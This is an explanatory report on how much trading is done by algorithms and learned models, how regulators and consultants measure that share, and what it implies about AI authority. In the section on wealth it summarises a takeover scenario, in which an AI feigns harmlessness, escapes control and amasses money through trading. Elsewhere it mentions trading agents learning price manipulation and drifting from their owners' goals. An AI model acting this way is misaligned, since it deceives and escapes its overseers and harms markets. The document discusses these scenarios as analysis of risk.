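# How much financial trading is done by algorithms and machine learning, and what authority they hold

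## How a trade is decided, executed and counted

Algorithmic trading is trading in which a computer program sets at least some features of an order (its timing, price, size or venue) with little or no human action. Pension funds, banks, hedge funds and specialist trading firms use such programs to trade shares, bonds, currencies and futures, which are contracts to buy or sell something later at a price agreed now. A single percentage for algorithmic trading includes both programs that only carry out a sale a committee has already approved and programs that choose which shares to trade and when.

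On a modern exchange, a computer keeps an order book, a list of the prices and quantities at which traders are willing to buy or sell. A trader can add an order to the list and wait, or trade at once against an order already there. The buyer and seller in a trade can be very different kinds of trader.

### The steps of one trade

In a pension fund, for example, the trustees first decide the allocation, which is how much of the money goes into shares, bonds, property and so on. For the part in shares, a person or a program then forecasts which companies will do well or badly and how risky each one is. The fund uses this forecast to choose its positions, meaning how many shares of each company to hold. That choice also depends on the cost of trading and on how far the holdings would fall together in a bad month.

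The difference between what the fund holds and what it wants to hold becomes an order. A large order has a problem of its own, which traders call market impact: the selling pushes the price down before the seller has finished. To reduce it, the fund or its broker usually passes the order to an execution algorithm, a program that carries out a trade already decided on, usually by cutting a large "parent" order into many small "child" orders and sending them out over hours or days. The simplest version sends equal slices at equal intervals. (Later sections take up the formulas behind the more elaborate versions, and the learned models that now compete with them.)

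Each child order has to go to a trading venue. Staff at the SEC, the US securities regulator, describe the path of an ordinary American share order in their report on market conditions in early 2021. The investor places the order with a broker, which routes it to a national exchange, an alternative trading system (a trading venue that is not itself an exchange) or a market maker that trades away from the exchanges. Risk limits along the whole route cap the size of a position, a loss or a single order. Some of these limits are pre-trade controls, which are automatic checks that can block an order before it reaches the market.

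A person, a fixed rule or a learned model can do the deciding at almost every step, and one trade can mix all three.

| Step | A person | A fixed rule | A learned model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allocation | Trustees vote to hold less in shares | Return to 60% shares whenever the weight passes 65% | A model moves money as its own estimate of risk changes |
| Forecast | An analyst's judgement of a company | Rank shares by last year's return | A model fitted to past prices, accounts or news |
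| Positions | A fund manager's picks | Hold the top 50 shares in equal amounts | A model whose output is the portfolio itself |
| Splitting the order | A trader sends pieces by hand | Equal slices every five minutes | A model sizes each slice from the state of the order book |
| Venue | A trader picks a broker or exchange | Use the venue showing the best price | A model predicts where the order will fill |
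| Risk limits | A risk committee sets the ceiling | Block any order above the ceiling | A model estimates possible losses, and the firm sets the ceiling from them |

The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017) sets organisational requirements for firms that trade by algorithm. It distinguishes investment decision algorithms, which select the instrument to buy or sell, from order execution algorithms, which generate and submit the orders once that decision is made.

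Execution algorithms and investment decision algorithms differ in how much trading authority they hold. In this report, trading authority means the power to decide what is bought or sold, in what size and when, without a person approving each trade. An execution algorithm has little of it. It can choose to sell 400 shares at 10:42 and none at 10:43, but it can't decide to keep the shares, sell twice as many, or buy something else with the proceeds. An investment decision algorithm connected to the market has much more, up to whatever its risk limits allow.

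### What the law counts as algorithmic

The EU defines algorithmic trading in its second Markets in Financial Instruments Directive (MiFID II), and the UK has kept the wording. The *algorithmic trading* entry in the handbook of the UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) covers trading in which a computer algorithm "automatically determines individual parameters of orders" with "limited or no human intervention". These parameters include whether to start the order, its timing, price or quantity, and how to manage it after submission. The definition excludes systems that only route orders to venues, process orders without setting any parameter, confirm orders, or handle the paperwork after the trade.

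A trading system needs very little automation to meet the human-intervention condition in the UK definition of algorithmic trading. *Article 18 Algorithmic trading* (Better Regulation, a legal database's copy of the UK rule) requires only that the system make decisions at any one of the stages of initiating, generating, routing or executing an order, according to preset parameters. Routers are a borderline case, and the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA, 2022) includes them in the definition if they slice an order before execution or automatically redirect the unfilled part to another venue, but not if they only forward the order.

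An order still counts as algorithmic when a trader has to click "approve" before it goes out, according to ESMA's supervisory briefing (2026), which is guidance and not binding law, because an algorithm set the order's parameters. The legal category therefore includes orders from programs that have no trading authority in the sense used here, because a human must approve every order.

A count of algorithmic trades can overstate the authority of programs, but it can also miss some of it. ESMA's definition of algorithmic trading excludes an algorithm that only informs a trader of an opportunity, provided the execution is not algorithmic either. Suppose a learned model selects a share each morning, and a fund manager who long ago stopped questioning its choices types in the order by hand. The trade falls outside the definition, although the model effectively chose it.

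ESMA, a supervisor, also judges that professional trading without algorithms is now the exception, but it gives no count. *ESMA Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU*, a commentary by the law firm CMS, points out that many buy-side investment firms, such as fund managers, have no direct connection to trading venues. They reach the market through another firm's system, often a broker's, and the algorithm may belong to the broker.

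Regulators collect some information about the investment decision. The FCA's *Identification of person or computer algorithm responsible for the investment decision*, part of the rules on transaction reports, requires an investment firm to name the person or computer algorithm within the firm responsible for the decision to acquire or dispose of an instrument. This applies only when the firm trades for itself or has discretion over a client's money. If a pension fund decides to sell and instructs a broker to do so, the broker has no investment decision of its own to report.

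High-frequency trading (HFT) is very fast automated trading, usually for a firm's own account, with many orders and short holding periods. EU Monitor's summary of MiFID II defines it only by computer programs, high speed and rapidly updating data, which leaves room for argument over which firms count. Market making means standing ready to buy at one price and sell at a slightly higher one, and earning the difference. Many high-frequency firms are market makers, but some trade in other ways, and a bank dealer who quotes prices over the telephone is also a market maker.

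### Rules, learned models and models that keep learning

The legal definition of algorithmic trading covers programs whether or not they use machine learning. ESMA notes that neither MiFID II nor the technical standard on algorithmic trading addresses artificial intelligence specifically, and its list of qualifying activities includes machine-learning strategies alongside order slicing and rebalancing by preset rules. Figures based on this definition therefore don't show how much trading uses machine learning.

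In a rule-based system, people write the response to each input in advance. For example, a complete rule could be "If the price falls 2% below yesterday's close, sell a tenth of the holding." A rule may be long and its effects may surprise the people who wrote it, but anyone with the code can look up what it will do.

A learned model gets its responses from data. People choose the data, the type of model, the limits on it and a goal, such as predicting the next minute's price change. A fitting procedure then adjusts the model's internal numbers until its outputs match past records well. Nobody writes the rule that links inputs to outputs, and in a large model that rule may be impossible to state simply.

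Some learned models never change after training. An adaptive model keeps changing in use, either by retraining or by learning from its own trades, and these two methods differ substantially. A firm might refit its model on the last day of each month and then freeze it, so that it runs a fixed program until the next refit. Its trades vary with prices, but the same input produces the same response throughout the month, apart from any randomness the designers included. The firm can test the exact version it will use, compare it with last month's, and go back if the new one works badly.

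A model that learns while it trades keeps changing. It may respond to a falling price differently in the afternoon than it did at the opening because of what happened in between, including the effects of its own orders. If its selling pushed a price down, for example, it then learns from that fall. A test before launch therefore covers only the model's starting point, though the firm can still put hard limits on it.

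ESMA's briefing lists retraining a machine-learning component among the changes after which good practice would be to consider retesting. It also warns that small recalibrations, if unchecked, can add up to a material, untested change in a model's output. A monthly schedule at least gives the firm an obvious date to check the model. A report that a firm "uses machine learning to trade" therefore leaves out which step the model handles and whether the model changes between tests.

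### Counting one side or both

Suppose the pension fund's investment committee votes to sell $100 million of shares. The fund's broker puts the order through an execution algorithm. High-frequency firms buy $60 million of the shares, other institutions' execution algorithms buy $30 million, and traders working by hand buy the remaining $10 million.

The algorithmic share of this trading depends on how it is counted. All the selling was algorithmic, so every dollar of volume had an algorithm on at least one side, and counting that way gives 100%. Counting purchases and sales separately doubles the total to $200 million, of which $100 million of sales and $90 million of purchases were algorithmic, or 95%. The high-frequency share changes much more with the method, because in this example high-frequency trading appears only among the buyers.

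| What is counted | Numerator | Denominator | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trades with an algorithm on at least one side | $100 million | $100 million | 100% |
| Trades with an algorithm on both sides | $90 million | $100 million | 90% |
| Algorithmic purchases and sales | $190 million | $200 million | 95% |
| Trades with a high-frequency firm on one side | $60 million | $100 million | 60% |
| High-frequency purchases and sales | $60 million | $200 million | 30% |
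| Sales that a program decided to make | $0 | $100 million | 0% |

All six rows are correct. The last differs most from the usual headline, because people alone made the decision to sell. The high-frequency firms' programs presumably chose their own purchases, which made up $60 million of the $200 million. Either fund managers or models may have chosen the $30 million of purchases made through other institutions' algorithms, since execution algorithms carry out both kinds of decision and the trades look the same from outside.

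The two-sided share equals the share of trades with algorithms on both sides plus half the share with an algorithm on just one (here 90% plus half of 10%). In *Automated Trading in Futures Markets*, Haynes and Roberts (2019), two economists at the US futures regulator, used transaction records from the exchange operator CME. For the E-mini S&P 500, a futures contract on an index of large American companies, they found automated systems on both sides of 55.3% of volume between November 2016 and October 2018, on one side of 35.1%, and on neither side of 8.9%. The two-sided share is therefore 72.9%, while the share with at least one automated side is 90.4%.

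The denominator can also leave out some futures trades made outside the electronic market, which the parties negotiate privately as blocks or make in a trading pit. For a small group of futures contracts on sectors of the US stock market, Haynes and Roberts classified 39.4% of volume as traded outside the electronic platform, 46.3% as automated and 14.2% as manual. Automated trading was thus 46% of all volume in those contracts, but about 77% of the electronic volume.

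Volume counts every time an asset changes hands, so resale can raise high-frequency firms' share of it even when they don't end up owning the asset. If the high-frequency firms in the example sell their $60 million of shares to long-term investors within the hour, total volume rises to $160 million, and a high-frequency firm is on one side of $120 million of it. Their one-sided share rises from 60% to 75% and their two-sided share from 30% to 37.5%, while their holdings return to zero. Fast traders work much like this. Haynes and Roberts found that in many futures contracts the median holding period for the volume of large automated traders was much less than a day, and often under a minute.

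A share of trading means nothing until whoever reports it has stated the numerator and the denominator.

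## Four views of what the figures show

People draw very different conclusions about AI from the same trading share. Some writers conclude that machines already run the markets and that people have largely lost control (the control view). Many traders and supervisors answer that the machines mostly carry out decisions people have made (the execution view). Writers on superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, give the share less weight because a capable enough system could build wealth from any account (the wealth view). Several central bankers worry that many systems will react alike in a crisis, even if no single system gains power (the herding view).

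### The control view: machines already run the markets

Davey (2017) wrote *The Financial World of AI* for the Future of Life Institute, a think tank that works on large-scale risks from technology. The article opens with the claim that algorithms manage over half of trading volume in US shares. Davey then predicts that AI "will continue to assume control over important financial decisions". The word "continue" implies that the programs behind that volume already have some control.

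Michael Wellman, a computer scientist at the University of Michigan whom Davey interviewed, gives reasons to worry that don't depend on the exact share of trading done by algorithms. Trading agents respond faster than people can follow, are easy to copy, act independently and adapt. One might learn to manipulate prices even though nobody programmed it to. For example, it could learn spoofing, which means placing a bid and cancelling it before anyone can trade against it, so that others misjudge demand. Wellman also says that secrecy in finance keeps academics from knowing how much manipulation firms have already automated.

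Press figures from the same period go further than "over half". The World Economic Forum's *Has automated trading hijacked the stock market?* (2018) estimates that people choosing a particular company's shares account for perhaps 10% of trades. Another 40% or so reflect decisions to invest in a whole market or industry, for instance through an index fund. The remaining half, on this estimate, come from computers responding to price changes that other computers caused. The World Economic Forum's *Why AI hasn’t taken over the financial markets. Yet* collects similar claims, including a December 2018 CNBC headline about "machines that control 80% of the US stock market". It is unclear from the headline whether the 80% refers to trading, holdings or decisions. Goehmann (2025), writing for the London School of Economics, wrote that algorithms drive "the vast majority of trades".

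*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) treats the Flash Crash of 6 May 2010 as a historical precedent for gradual loss of control. US share indices fell and rebounded in less than half an hour that day, and the fall temporarily erased almost $1 trillion in market value. The collapse took minutes, but the move to automated high-frequency trading had taken years and required no sudden advance in what AI could do. The paper acknowledges that the crash caused no deaths and no loss of human autonomy.

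Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that people could lose control of the economy bit by bit, but they don't cite algorithmic trading as proof that the process is well advanced. Their main text gives no figure for the share of trading done by algorithms. They write that people have delegated only "some small amount of choices" to algorithms for product recommendation, trading and logistics, and that individual humans still guide most economic activity. Markets that move too fast for people to take part appear only in their account of an extreme future.

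Kulveit and colleagues argue that the economy serves people fairly well because it depends on their work and spending. Once AI systems make better and faster investment decisions, a company that insists on close human oversight falls behind one that doesn't, so each company hands over more authority to keep up. This can happen without any AI seeking power. In financial markets, their argument implies that a fund whose managers approve every trade would lose clients to one whose managers had stopped doing so. Regulation could slow the process, but Kulveit and colleagues expect companies to look for ways around any rule that costs them enough.

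Kulveit and colleagues suggest several ways to measure how far this has gone, including the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI systems mainly make and "the scale of unsupervised AI spending". Unsupervised spending is a much closer measure of trading authority than algorithms' share of trading volume. A pension fund's execution algorithm, for example, would add a great deal to algorithmic volume but little or nothing to unsupervised spending.

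### The execution view: people keep the decisions that matter

On this view, the pension fund's sale in the previous section is typical of the market. A committee decided to sell, and an execution algorithm only carried out the decision. A high algorithmic share of trading therefore can't show that people have stopped making investment decisions.

Bostrom (2014) makes the same distinction in passing in *Superintelligence*. He writes that some automated systems at large investing houses only carry out a human fund manager's orders, while others pursue complicated strategies that adapt to market conditions. He doesn't estimate how much trading each kind does.

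Breeden (2026), a deputy governor of the Bank of England, said in her June speech *Agents of change* that trading firms for now mostly use autonomous AI for lower-risk operational tasks such as research. She cited a review by practitioners for the Financial Markets Standards Board and added that the position "could change quickly". In April, the Bank's Financial Policy Committee, which watches for risks to the whole financial system, had similarly found that the system had not adopted generative or agentic AI "in a manner that would present systemic risk" (quoted in CNA's *I built an AI trading platform in six days. That's terrifying*, a commentary by a researcher in Canada). The committee also expected the risks to grow, perhaps rapidly.

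Traders seem to agree about the present. *Agentic traders 'a long way off', say their human counterparts* (St. Clair, 2026) reports that they expect the risk of a rogue agent and the value of human relationships to keep them in work for a while. They have an interest in believing this, but a fund does have good reason to hesitate before giving an account to a program that might exceed its instructions.

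Breeden and the committee were describing generative AI and AI agents. A model that ranks shares from past prices and accounts may be neither, and hedge funds could give such a model a good deal of authority without contradicting either of them. The execution view also assumes that managers actually question a model's choices before acting on them.

### The wealth view: the share is the wrong measure

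Bostrom writes that high-frequency traders account for more than half of the shares traded on US markets. He offers this as an example of what narrow AI, meaning systems with a small range of abilities, could already do. His case for worrying about superintelligence doesn't depend on this figure. He calls his own account of the Flash Crash a "digression" because the programs were not especially intelligent and the threat they created was fundamentally different from the one his book is about.

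*Superintelligence 8*, an online reading group's summary of the sixth chapter of Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, lists six "superpowers" that would help an AI take control of the world: improving its own intelligence, strategy, social manipulation, hacking, technology research and economic productivity. Economic productivity matters because it brings in money to spend on the others. An AI with a few strong skills could use them to acquire more. In the takeover scenario, the AI improves itself, pretends to be harmless while it prepares, escapes human control if necessary, and acts openly only when it no longer needs to hide.

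Bostrom says an AI has a superpower only if its ability substantially exceeds the combined ability of the rest of civilisation. A system that merely beat most hedge funds would fall far short of that.

The algorithmic share of trading volume would be a poor warning that an AI was amassing money. Suppose an AI starts with $10,000 and doubles it every month. After a year it has about $41 million, too little to stand out in a large stock market, and the algorithmic share of trading could be unchanged. After two years it has about $168 billion. This example assumes the AI can keep doubling its money once the account is large, which market impact makes much harder (the section on how much one AI system could gain by trading covers the limits).

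People in the discussion below the summary singled out trading as the way to earn the money, though the summary itself doesn't. One commenter feared an AI that gathered trillions from the stock market, since its owners could then pay for research into more general and more powerful AI. Another replied that the world would sooner close the stock markets permanently than tolerate such dominance by a single actor. A third was more worried by an AI that ran a shipping business, because it would know how to act in the physical world. In a further comment, someone conceded that the trading AI would have to be much better than its competitors and pointed out that it would expand more by hiring people than by doing the work itself.

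So the argument could fail if skill at trading doesn't lead to great wealth, or if great wealth doesn't lead to power because governments can freeze accounts or shut an exchange. *Superintelligence 8* also quotes a broader objection from the computer scientist Ernest Davis. He writes that Bostrom assumes a large gain in intelligence brings a correspondingly large gain in power, but that a supercomputer might be to people what an elephant is to a mouse.

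Kulveit and colleagues give a later, slower version of the argument. In their account, AI systems as a group gain control of a growing share of economic resources, and some might in effect own themselves. Competition between companies moves money to AI systems, so no single system has to outsmart the market.

### The herding view: many systems react alike

Bostrom's retelling of the Flash Crash explains how simple programs can together cause a collapse. At 2:32 p.m. a mutual fund company started an algorithm to sell a large number of E-mini S&P 500 futures at a rate tied to the market's liquidity, which is how easily traders can buy or sell without moving the price. High-frequency firms bought the contracts and, because their programs were set to get rid of them quickly, sold them on to each other. This raised trading volume, which the selling algorithm treated as a measure of liquidity,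 so it sold faster. Then the high-frequency firms began to withdraw, and prices kept falling until an automatic circuit breaker halted trading at 2:45. Trading resumed five seconds later and prices soon began to recover, without any program having gained lasting power.

Central bankers fear that learned models could make such episodes more common, because separate firms may end up with nearly the same model. Breeden warned that AI agents which respond similarly to the same triggers could amplify volatility in a crisis, especially if their objectives drift from those their owners set. She therefore asks whether the financial system can "observe and contain" what the agents do, as well as whether each firm can use its models properly. The Bank is working with the Bundesbank and the Bank for International Settlements, a bank for central banks, to test in simulations which features of agents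 produce herding. CNA reports that Jonathan Hall, a member of the Bank's Financial Policy Committee, has warned of a "monoculture" in which firms lose all financial incentive to use a different model.

*On the use of artificial intelligence in financial regulations* (2023) argues that the danger comes from how capable AI is. Banks and funds try to make profits in normal times and to survive in a crisis. When prices fall, a system that is very good at finding the best strategy will find the quickest way to leave the market, and if every firm has such a system, they will all try to leave at once. The paper starts from risks that AI-safety researchers had identified, including malicious use, misinformation and loss of human control, and adapts them to finance.

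*Artificial Intelligence and Systemic Risk* (2026) expresses the idea as a systemic risk multiplier, 1/(1 − φρβ/λ′), where φ, ρ and β are the strengths of the channels through which AI adds to risk, and λ′ scales their product. If φρβ/λ′ is 0.2, the multiplier is 1.25. At 0.5 it is 2, and at 0.8 it is 5, so each equal step adds more than the last. Because the formula multiplies φ, ρ and β together, the multiplier stays close to 1 if any one of them is close to zero. According to the paper, AI can therefore still reduce costs and improve prices where models differ, feedback is weak or few firms have adopted it.

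The paper also cites a trading share of 60–80% of equity volume, from 2011 and 2014 studies. Its examples are more recent. Japan's Nikkei index fell 12.4% on one day in August 2024 after a modest change in interest rates, and shares of the taxi-app company Lyft jumped 67% after a typing error. The studies cited alongside these examples date from 2014 and 2017, so they can support the general mechanism but not the claim that algorithms caused either event.

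The Economist's *The rise of the financial machines* accepts that regulators have reason to worry about liquidity vanishing when markets fall, but argues that humans are capable of "causing carnage on their own" and that computers can help manage risk. The CNA commentary is by a hydrologist who had never traded but used an AI coding tool to build, in six days, a platform that trades prediction markets without supervision. He thinks central banks are right about the danger of common models but are watching the wrong people, since thousands of amateurs can now build agents on the same few language models.

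### Where the views fit together

One person can hold several of these views. Breeden accepts the execution view of current AI agents but fears herding in the future. Kulveit and colleagues agree with the execution view about the present and with the control view about where things are heading. Bostrom distinguishes the Flash Crash from superintelligence, but he still concludes from it that risk can build up unnoticed in a system of simple parts, and that some safeguards have to be automatic because people are too slow.

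The control and execution views conflict over whether programs or people now make most of the decisions behind the volume. The wealth and herding views are hard to combine, because an AI must be much better than its rivals to grow very rich by trading, while herding requires the rivals to be much alike. Both could still happen in one market, at different times or among different traders.

### The questions that divide them

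| Question | Findings that would favour a view | Findings that would count the other way |
|---|---|---|
| What do the shares count? | Control: programs that chose the trades themselves account for most algorithmic volume | Execution: most of it carries out decisions people had already made |
| How much of the decision is learned? | Control: learned models choose the positions for a large part of invested money | Execution: learned models mainly time and split orders, or fixed rules still do most of the work |
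| Do AI agents hold trading authority, and do they trade well? | Control and wealth: agents run large accounts without approval and beat the market after costs | Execution: people approve the trades, or agents with real money do no better than an index fund |
| Do limits bind? | Control: firms loosen limits to compete, or agents find ways around them | Execution: people set the limits, and the limits stop programs in practice |
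| Does skill at trading scale into wealth? | Wealth: a strategy's returns hold up as the account grows into the billions | Against wealth: the profits shrink as the account grows |
| Do learned traders move together? | Herding: models that separate firms built sell at the same moment on the same signal | Against herding: their trades differ, or they steady prices when others sell |

Some of these findings need a comparison before they can support any of the four views. Evidence that learned models all sold on a bad day would support the herding view only if their trades were more closely correlated than those of human traders or rule-based systems. An agent's profit over a few months could come from luck, or from taking risks that had not yet led to losses.

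Limits could also work as intended at each firm without protecting the market. If a hundred firms each cap their losses and their programs all sell when they reach the cap, the price still collapses. Surveys of firms can show who approves a trade, but they are poor evidence of what happens when everyone sells, and records of joint selling don't show who made the decision.

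## Measured shares in equities, futures and currencies

The strongest evidence on automated trading comes from American futures markets, where every electronic order is labelled as manual or automated. Automated orders made up about 70% of volume at the exchange operator CME in the two years to October 2018. The familiar figures for shares and currencies are weaker. They come from consultants' estimates, a sample of one month's trading and a survey of banks and funds. Most cover only part of algorithmic trading, and the newest dates from 2020.

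### US shares: where "60 to 80%" comes from

The range dates from 2009, when it described high-frequency trading. Aite Group's *New World Order* (February 2009) put high-frequency firms at more than 60% of average daily volume in US shares. In July, TABB Group, a rival consultancy, gave 73% in a commentary on the theft of trading software. TABB later cut its estimate to 70% and published a 500-word account of its method, according to Global Custodian's *New TABB Group Research On High-Frequency Trading*. Its analyst Sussman said the firm didn't ordinarily like to reveal its methods but thought the issue too important to ignore.

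WatersTechnology's *The Industry Needs to Come Together on Policing Itself* cites a later, lower TABB estimate of 51% of the shares traded on an average day, down from 61% in 2009. In the middle of 2009, however, TABB had announced a figure of 73%. The firm may have changed its method, or the 73% may have described a few busy months and the 61% the whole year. A day after reading about the 51% in The New York Times, the WatersTechnology writer found an Australian newspaper still giving 70%.

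Estimates differ partly because they measure shares of different totals. In one newsletter, the economics consultancy Brattle (2011) put high-frequency firms at over 70% of trading volume on US share exchanges and also gave TABB's figure of 56% of all US share trading by value in 2010. These could both be right, because many American share trades take place away from the exchanges, and measuring by value gives less weight to low-priced shares than counting shares does. For example, if the exchanges handled three quarters of all trading, and high-frequency firms did 70% of that but only 14% of the rest, their share of the total would be 56%.

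People also lost track of who had estimated what. Wikipedia credited Aite with TABB's estimate that high-frequency firms did 73% of US share trading in 2009. Skinner (2010), a finance blogger, complained about Wikipedia's claim. He thought the number was wrong and preferred the 60% that Reuters gave.

Skinner also complained that people were treating high-frequency and algorithmic trading as the same thing, although an algorithm may equally well trade for a fund that holds its shares for years. High-frequency trading is only part of algorithmic trading, so if high-frequency firms really did 60% of the volume, algorithms did at least that much. But labelling a high-frequency figure as algorithmic misleads readers about authority, because someone who sees "algorithms: 70%" can't tell that the number covers only high-frequency firms, whose programs usually choose their own trades.

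The Congressional Research Service's *High Frequency Trading*, a briefing for Congress last updated in April 2016, puts high-frequency trading at roughly 55% of volume in US shares and about 40% in European shares. It cites the first page of a working paper by Austin Gerig, released by the SEC in 2015, for both figures. That paper is about how high-frequency trading keeps the prices of different assets in step, so the figures are more likely to be background than Gerig's own results. A 2018 law then required staff at the SEC (2020) to report to Congress on the risks and benefits of algorithmic trading, rather than on how much trading it accounts for.

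Of these figures, TABB's have the clearest link to trading data, because the firm set out the volumes it used and sketched its method. They are still a consultancy's estimates rather than counts of orders that traders had to label. The highest of the early estimates is 73%, so the "80%" in later headlines about the US stock market must come from another source or measure something else.

Sussman testified to the Senate in October 2009, during a political dispute over flash orders, which an exchange shows to some traders for an instant before other markets can respond. Sussman (2009) had to remind the senators that flash orders were distinct from high-frequency trading in general and had made up only 3% of share volume at their peak. The 2009 estimates became famous in a debate where participants often disagreed about what they were counting.

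### European shares: two methods and two answers

In Europe, ESMA collected data on individual orders and then had to decide which were high-frequency. *High-frequency trading activity in EU equity markets* (Bouveret, Guillaumie and colleagues, 2014) covers 100 shares from nine EU countries, traded on 12 venues during May 2013. The data include about 10.5 million trades and 456 million messages, most of which were probably new, changed or cancelled orders.

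One method classified firms by their main business. The researchers used company websites, newspaper articles and industry events, and sometimes checked with supervisors, to identify 20 of the 394 trading groups as high-frequency firms. They counted all of those groups' trading, and no one else's, as high-frequency. By this method, high-frequency trading made up 24% of the value traded.

The other method classified trading only by behaviour. For each group and each share, the researchers measured how long orders lasted before the group changed or cancelled them. If the fastest tenth of these changes and cancellations took less than 100 milliseconds, all of the group's trading in that share counted as high-frequency. This method put high-frequency trading at 43%.

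A large bank is an example of why the estimates differ so much. One of its desks might quote prices for the bank's own account and revise them many times a second, while another slowly sells shares for a pension fund. The first method counts neither desk, because the bank isn't on the list of high-frequency firms. Under the second, the fast desk's activity can be enough to classify the whole bank as high-frequency, so the pension fund's slow sale is counted too. ESMA's data included a label for trading on a firm's own account, which could have separated the two desks, but its quality was too poor to use.

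Banks account for most of the gap. They did 61% of all trading by value, and roughly a third of that passed the speed test. Banks contributed 22 of the 43 percentage points, the listed high-frequency firms 19 and everyone else 2.

Bouveret and colleagues treat 24% as a lower bound and 43% as a likely upper bound, but neither is firm. The listed firms did 24% of the trading, and only 19 points of that passed the speed test. Adding the other 5 points to the 43% that passed gives 48% identified by at least one method. In Milan, the share was higher by type of firm (25%) than by speed (20%). In Madrid, it was 0% by type of firm and 32% by speed. The first figure was zero because none of the listed firms was a direct member of the exchange, and any that traded there through a broker would not have been counted.

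The behavioural share also depends on the choice of a 100-millisecond threshold. It falls to 37% at 50 milliseconds and rises to 60% at 500 milliseconds. Bouveret and colleagues note that a fixed threshold suits a measurement at one point in time but doesn't account for trading getting faster over the years. The same test on today's orders would probably classify many firms as high-frequency traders that nobody would describe that way.

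The methods can also show change in opposite directions. Germany's law on high-frequency trading came into force on 15 May 2013, halfway through the sample. On Deutsche Börse, the listed firms' share of value fell from 23% before that date to 19% after it, while the share that passed the speed test rose from 34% to 36%. Whether the law appears to have driven fast traders away therefore depends on the method used.

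High-frequency firms place many orders that never become trades, so their share also depends on whether one counts money, trades or orders.

| What ESMA counted, May 2013 | By type of firm | By lifetime of orders |
|---|---|---|
| Value traded | 24% | 43% |
| Number of trades | 30% | 49% |
| Number of orders | 58% | 76% |

A writer could therefore use one month's data to put high-frequency trading's share of the European market anywhere from 24% to 76%. An earlier ESMA publication, also covering 100 shares in nine countries, put the share at around 22% of value traded and 60% of orders, according to Finextra.

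Other obvious tests for high-frequency firms do no better. Counting every firm that rents space for its computers next to the exchange's would include brokers that do so only to serve clients. The number of orders per trade is also a poor test because it varies widely among high-frequency firms. The median firm on ESMA's list sent around 18 orders for each trade, but a quarter of the firms sent about 3 or fewer and a quarter sent about 64 or more.

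MiFID II, which the EU adopted in 2014, set a three-part legal test for high-frequency trading: equipment that cuts delays, a system that starts or handles orders without human intervention, and a high rate of messages during the day. A count based on this test would include a different set of traders from either of ESMA's methods, so it could not simply extend the 2013 figures. ESMA's figures of 24% and 43% cover only high-frequency trading, so they leave out slower execution algorithms, except those used by desks that were counted as high-frequency.

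### US futures: a label on every order

Each order sent to CME's electronic platform has a field where the sender marks it as manual or automated. An order that a person enters on a screen is manual. Quotes from a market-making program are automated, and so are the smaller orders that an execution algorithm splits a large order into, even if a committee decided on the large order.

Haynes and Roberts relied on these declarations, so they didn't need a list of firms or a speed threshold. The table gives their figures for each product group. The last column, each group's share of all CME volume, is the sum of the parts they report.

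| Product group | Automated, Nov 2014–Oct 2016 | Automated, Nov 2016–Oct 2018 | Manual, Nov 2016–Oct 2018 | Off the electronic platform, Nov 2016–Oct 2018 | Share of all volume, Nov 2016–Oct 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Currencies | 82.7% | 84.4% | 14.4% | 1.2% | 6% |
| Share indices | 71.6% | 73.7% | 25.1% | 1.2% | 16% |
| Interest rates | 66.8% | 71.2% | 25.3% | 3.5% | 48% |
| Metals | 54.1% | 67.6% | 29.4% | 3.0% | 4% |
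| Energy | 57.5% | 66.5% | 26.7% | 6.8% | 16% |
| Agriculture | 48.5% | 55.5% | 41.3% | 3.2% | 8–9% |

Weighting each group by its volume gives a share of about 70% for the whole exchange in the later period, up from about 65% in the earlier one. These are two-sided shares, which count purchases and sales separately. Interest-rate futures make up almost half of the volume, so they largely determine the exchange-wide share. The 84% for currency futures stands out most in the table but has little effect on the overall figure.

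Automation rose in every large group, and fastest where it had been low, but it did not rise in every market. Manual traders' share grew in futures on the NASDAQ 100, an index dominated by technology companies, even as volume rose from 134 million to 176 million contracts. In the E-mini S&P 500 and in crude oil, the share of trades with programs on both sides fell noticeably during the last two years of the data. Haynes and Roberts leave the reason to future research.

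The automated share also depends on why people trade the contract. Futures expire, so an investor who wants to keep a position has to replace the old contract with a later one. Traders often do this with a spread, a single trade that sells one contract and buys the other. Programs accounted for 77% of ordinary trading in the E-mini S&P 500 but only 32% of spread trading. The automated share therefore drops every few months as an expiry date approaches, and a sample taken then would make the market look much more manual than it usually is.

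A separate group of staff at the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), the US futures regulator, examined how traders entered orders in 30 contracts between January 2013 and December 2018. The CFTC (2019) reported that the automated share of orders rose in all commodity futures markets. Automated orders were smaller than manual ones and stayed in the order book for less time, and almost all of them set a limit on the price. Because they are smaller, their share of orders will be higher than their share of volume, so the study can't replace the table above. The staff also found that automation increased steadily each year, but the volatility of end-of-day prices did not follow the same trend.

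The label shows whether a person or a program sent the order, but not whether the program used a fixed rule or a learned model, or whether it chose the trade or was told to make it. Those missing distinctions matter more for the question of authority. The label also depends on the sender filling it in correctly, and trades that two parties negotiate privately have no label.

A Congressional Research Service briefing correctly reports that algorithmic systems took part in nearly 80% of currency futures volume between October 2012 and October 2014, but its summary wrongly presents that figure as the share of high-frequency trading. The 80% would also include an execution algorithm that spends all day selling for a pension fund, which is not high-frequency trading.

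The CFTC was still citing the 2016–18 results in July 2020, when it proposed new rules on the risks of electronic trading (CFTC 2020). Those results appear to be the latest public breakdown of their kind. The labels still exist, so the regulator could presumably repeat the exercise. Until it does, nobody outside the agency can say whether the rise continued after 2018 or levelled off.

### Currencies: electronic trading and algorithmic trading

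Most currency trading happens off exchanges, between banks and their customers or between banks. In spot trading, the two sides trade currencies at the current price for delivery almost at once. The Bank for International Settlements (BIS) collects the main statistics, and people regularly confuse two of them.

The electronic share is the larger of the two. The BIS's *FX execution algorithms and market functioning* (2020) puts it at about 70% of spot currency trading in 2019, up from about 55% in 2010. "Electronic" describes how the two sides deal with each other. If a company treasurer asks three banks for a price on a screen and clicks on the best one, the trade is electronic, even though she chose the amount, the moment and the price herself and might have made the same trade by telephone ten years earlier.

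Execution algorithms account for the smaller share. In the same report, a study group of central bankers estimated that they handled 10–20% of daily spot trading in the major currencies, or roughly $200–400 billion a day, which implies a spot market of about $2 trillion a day.

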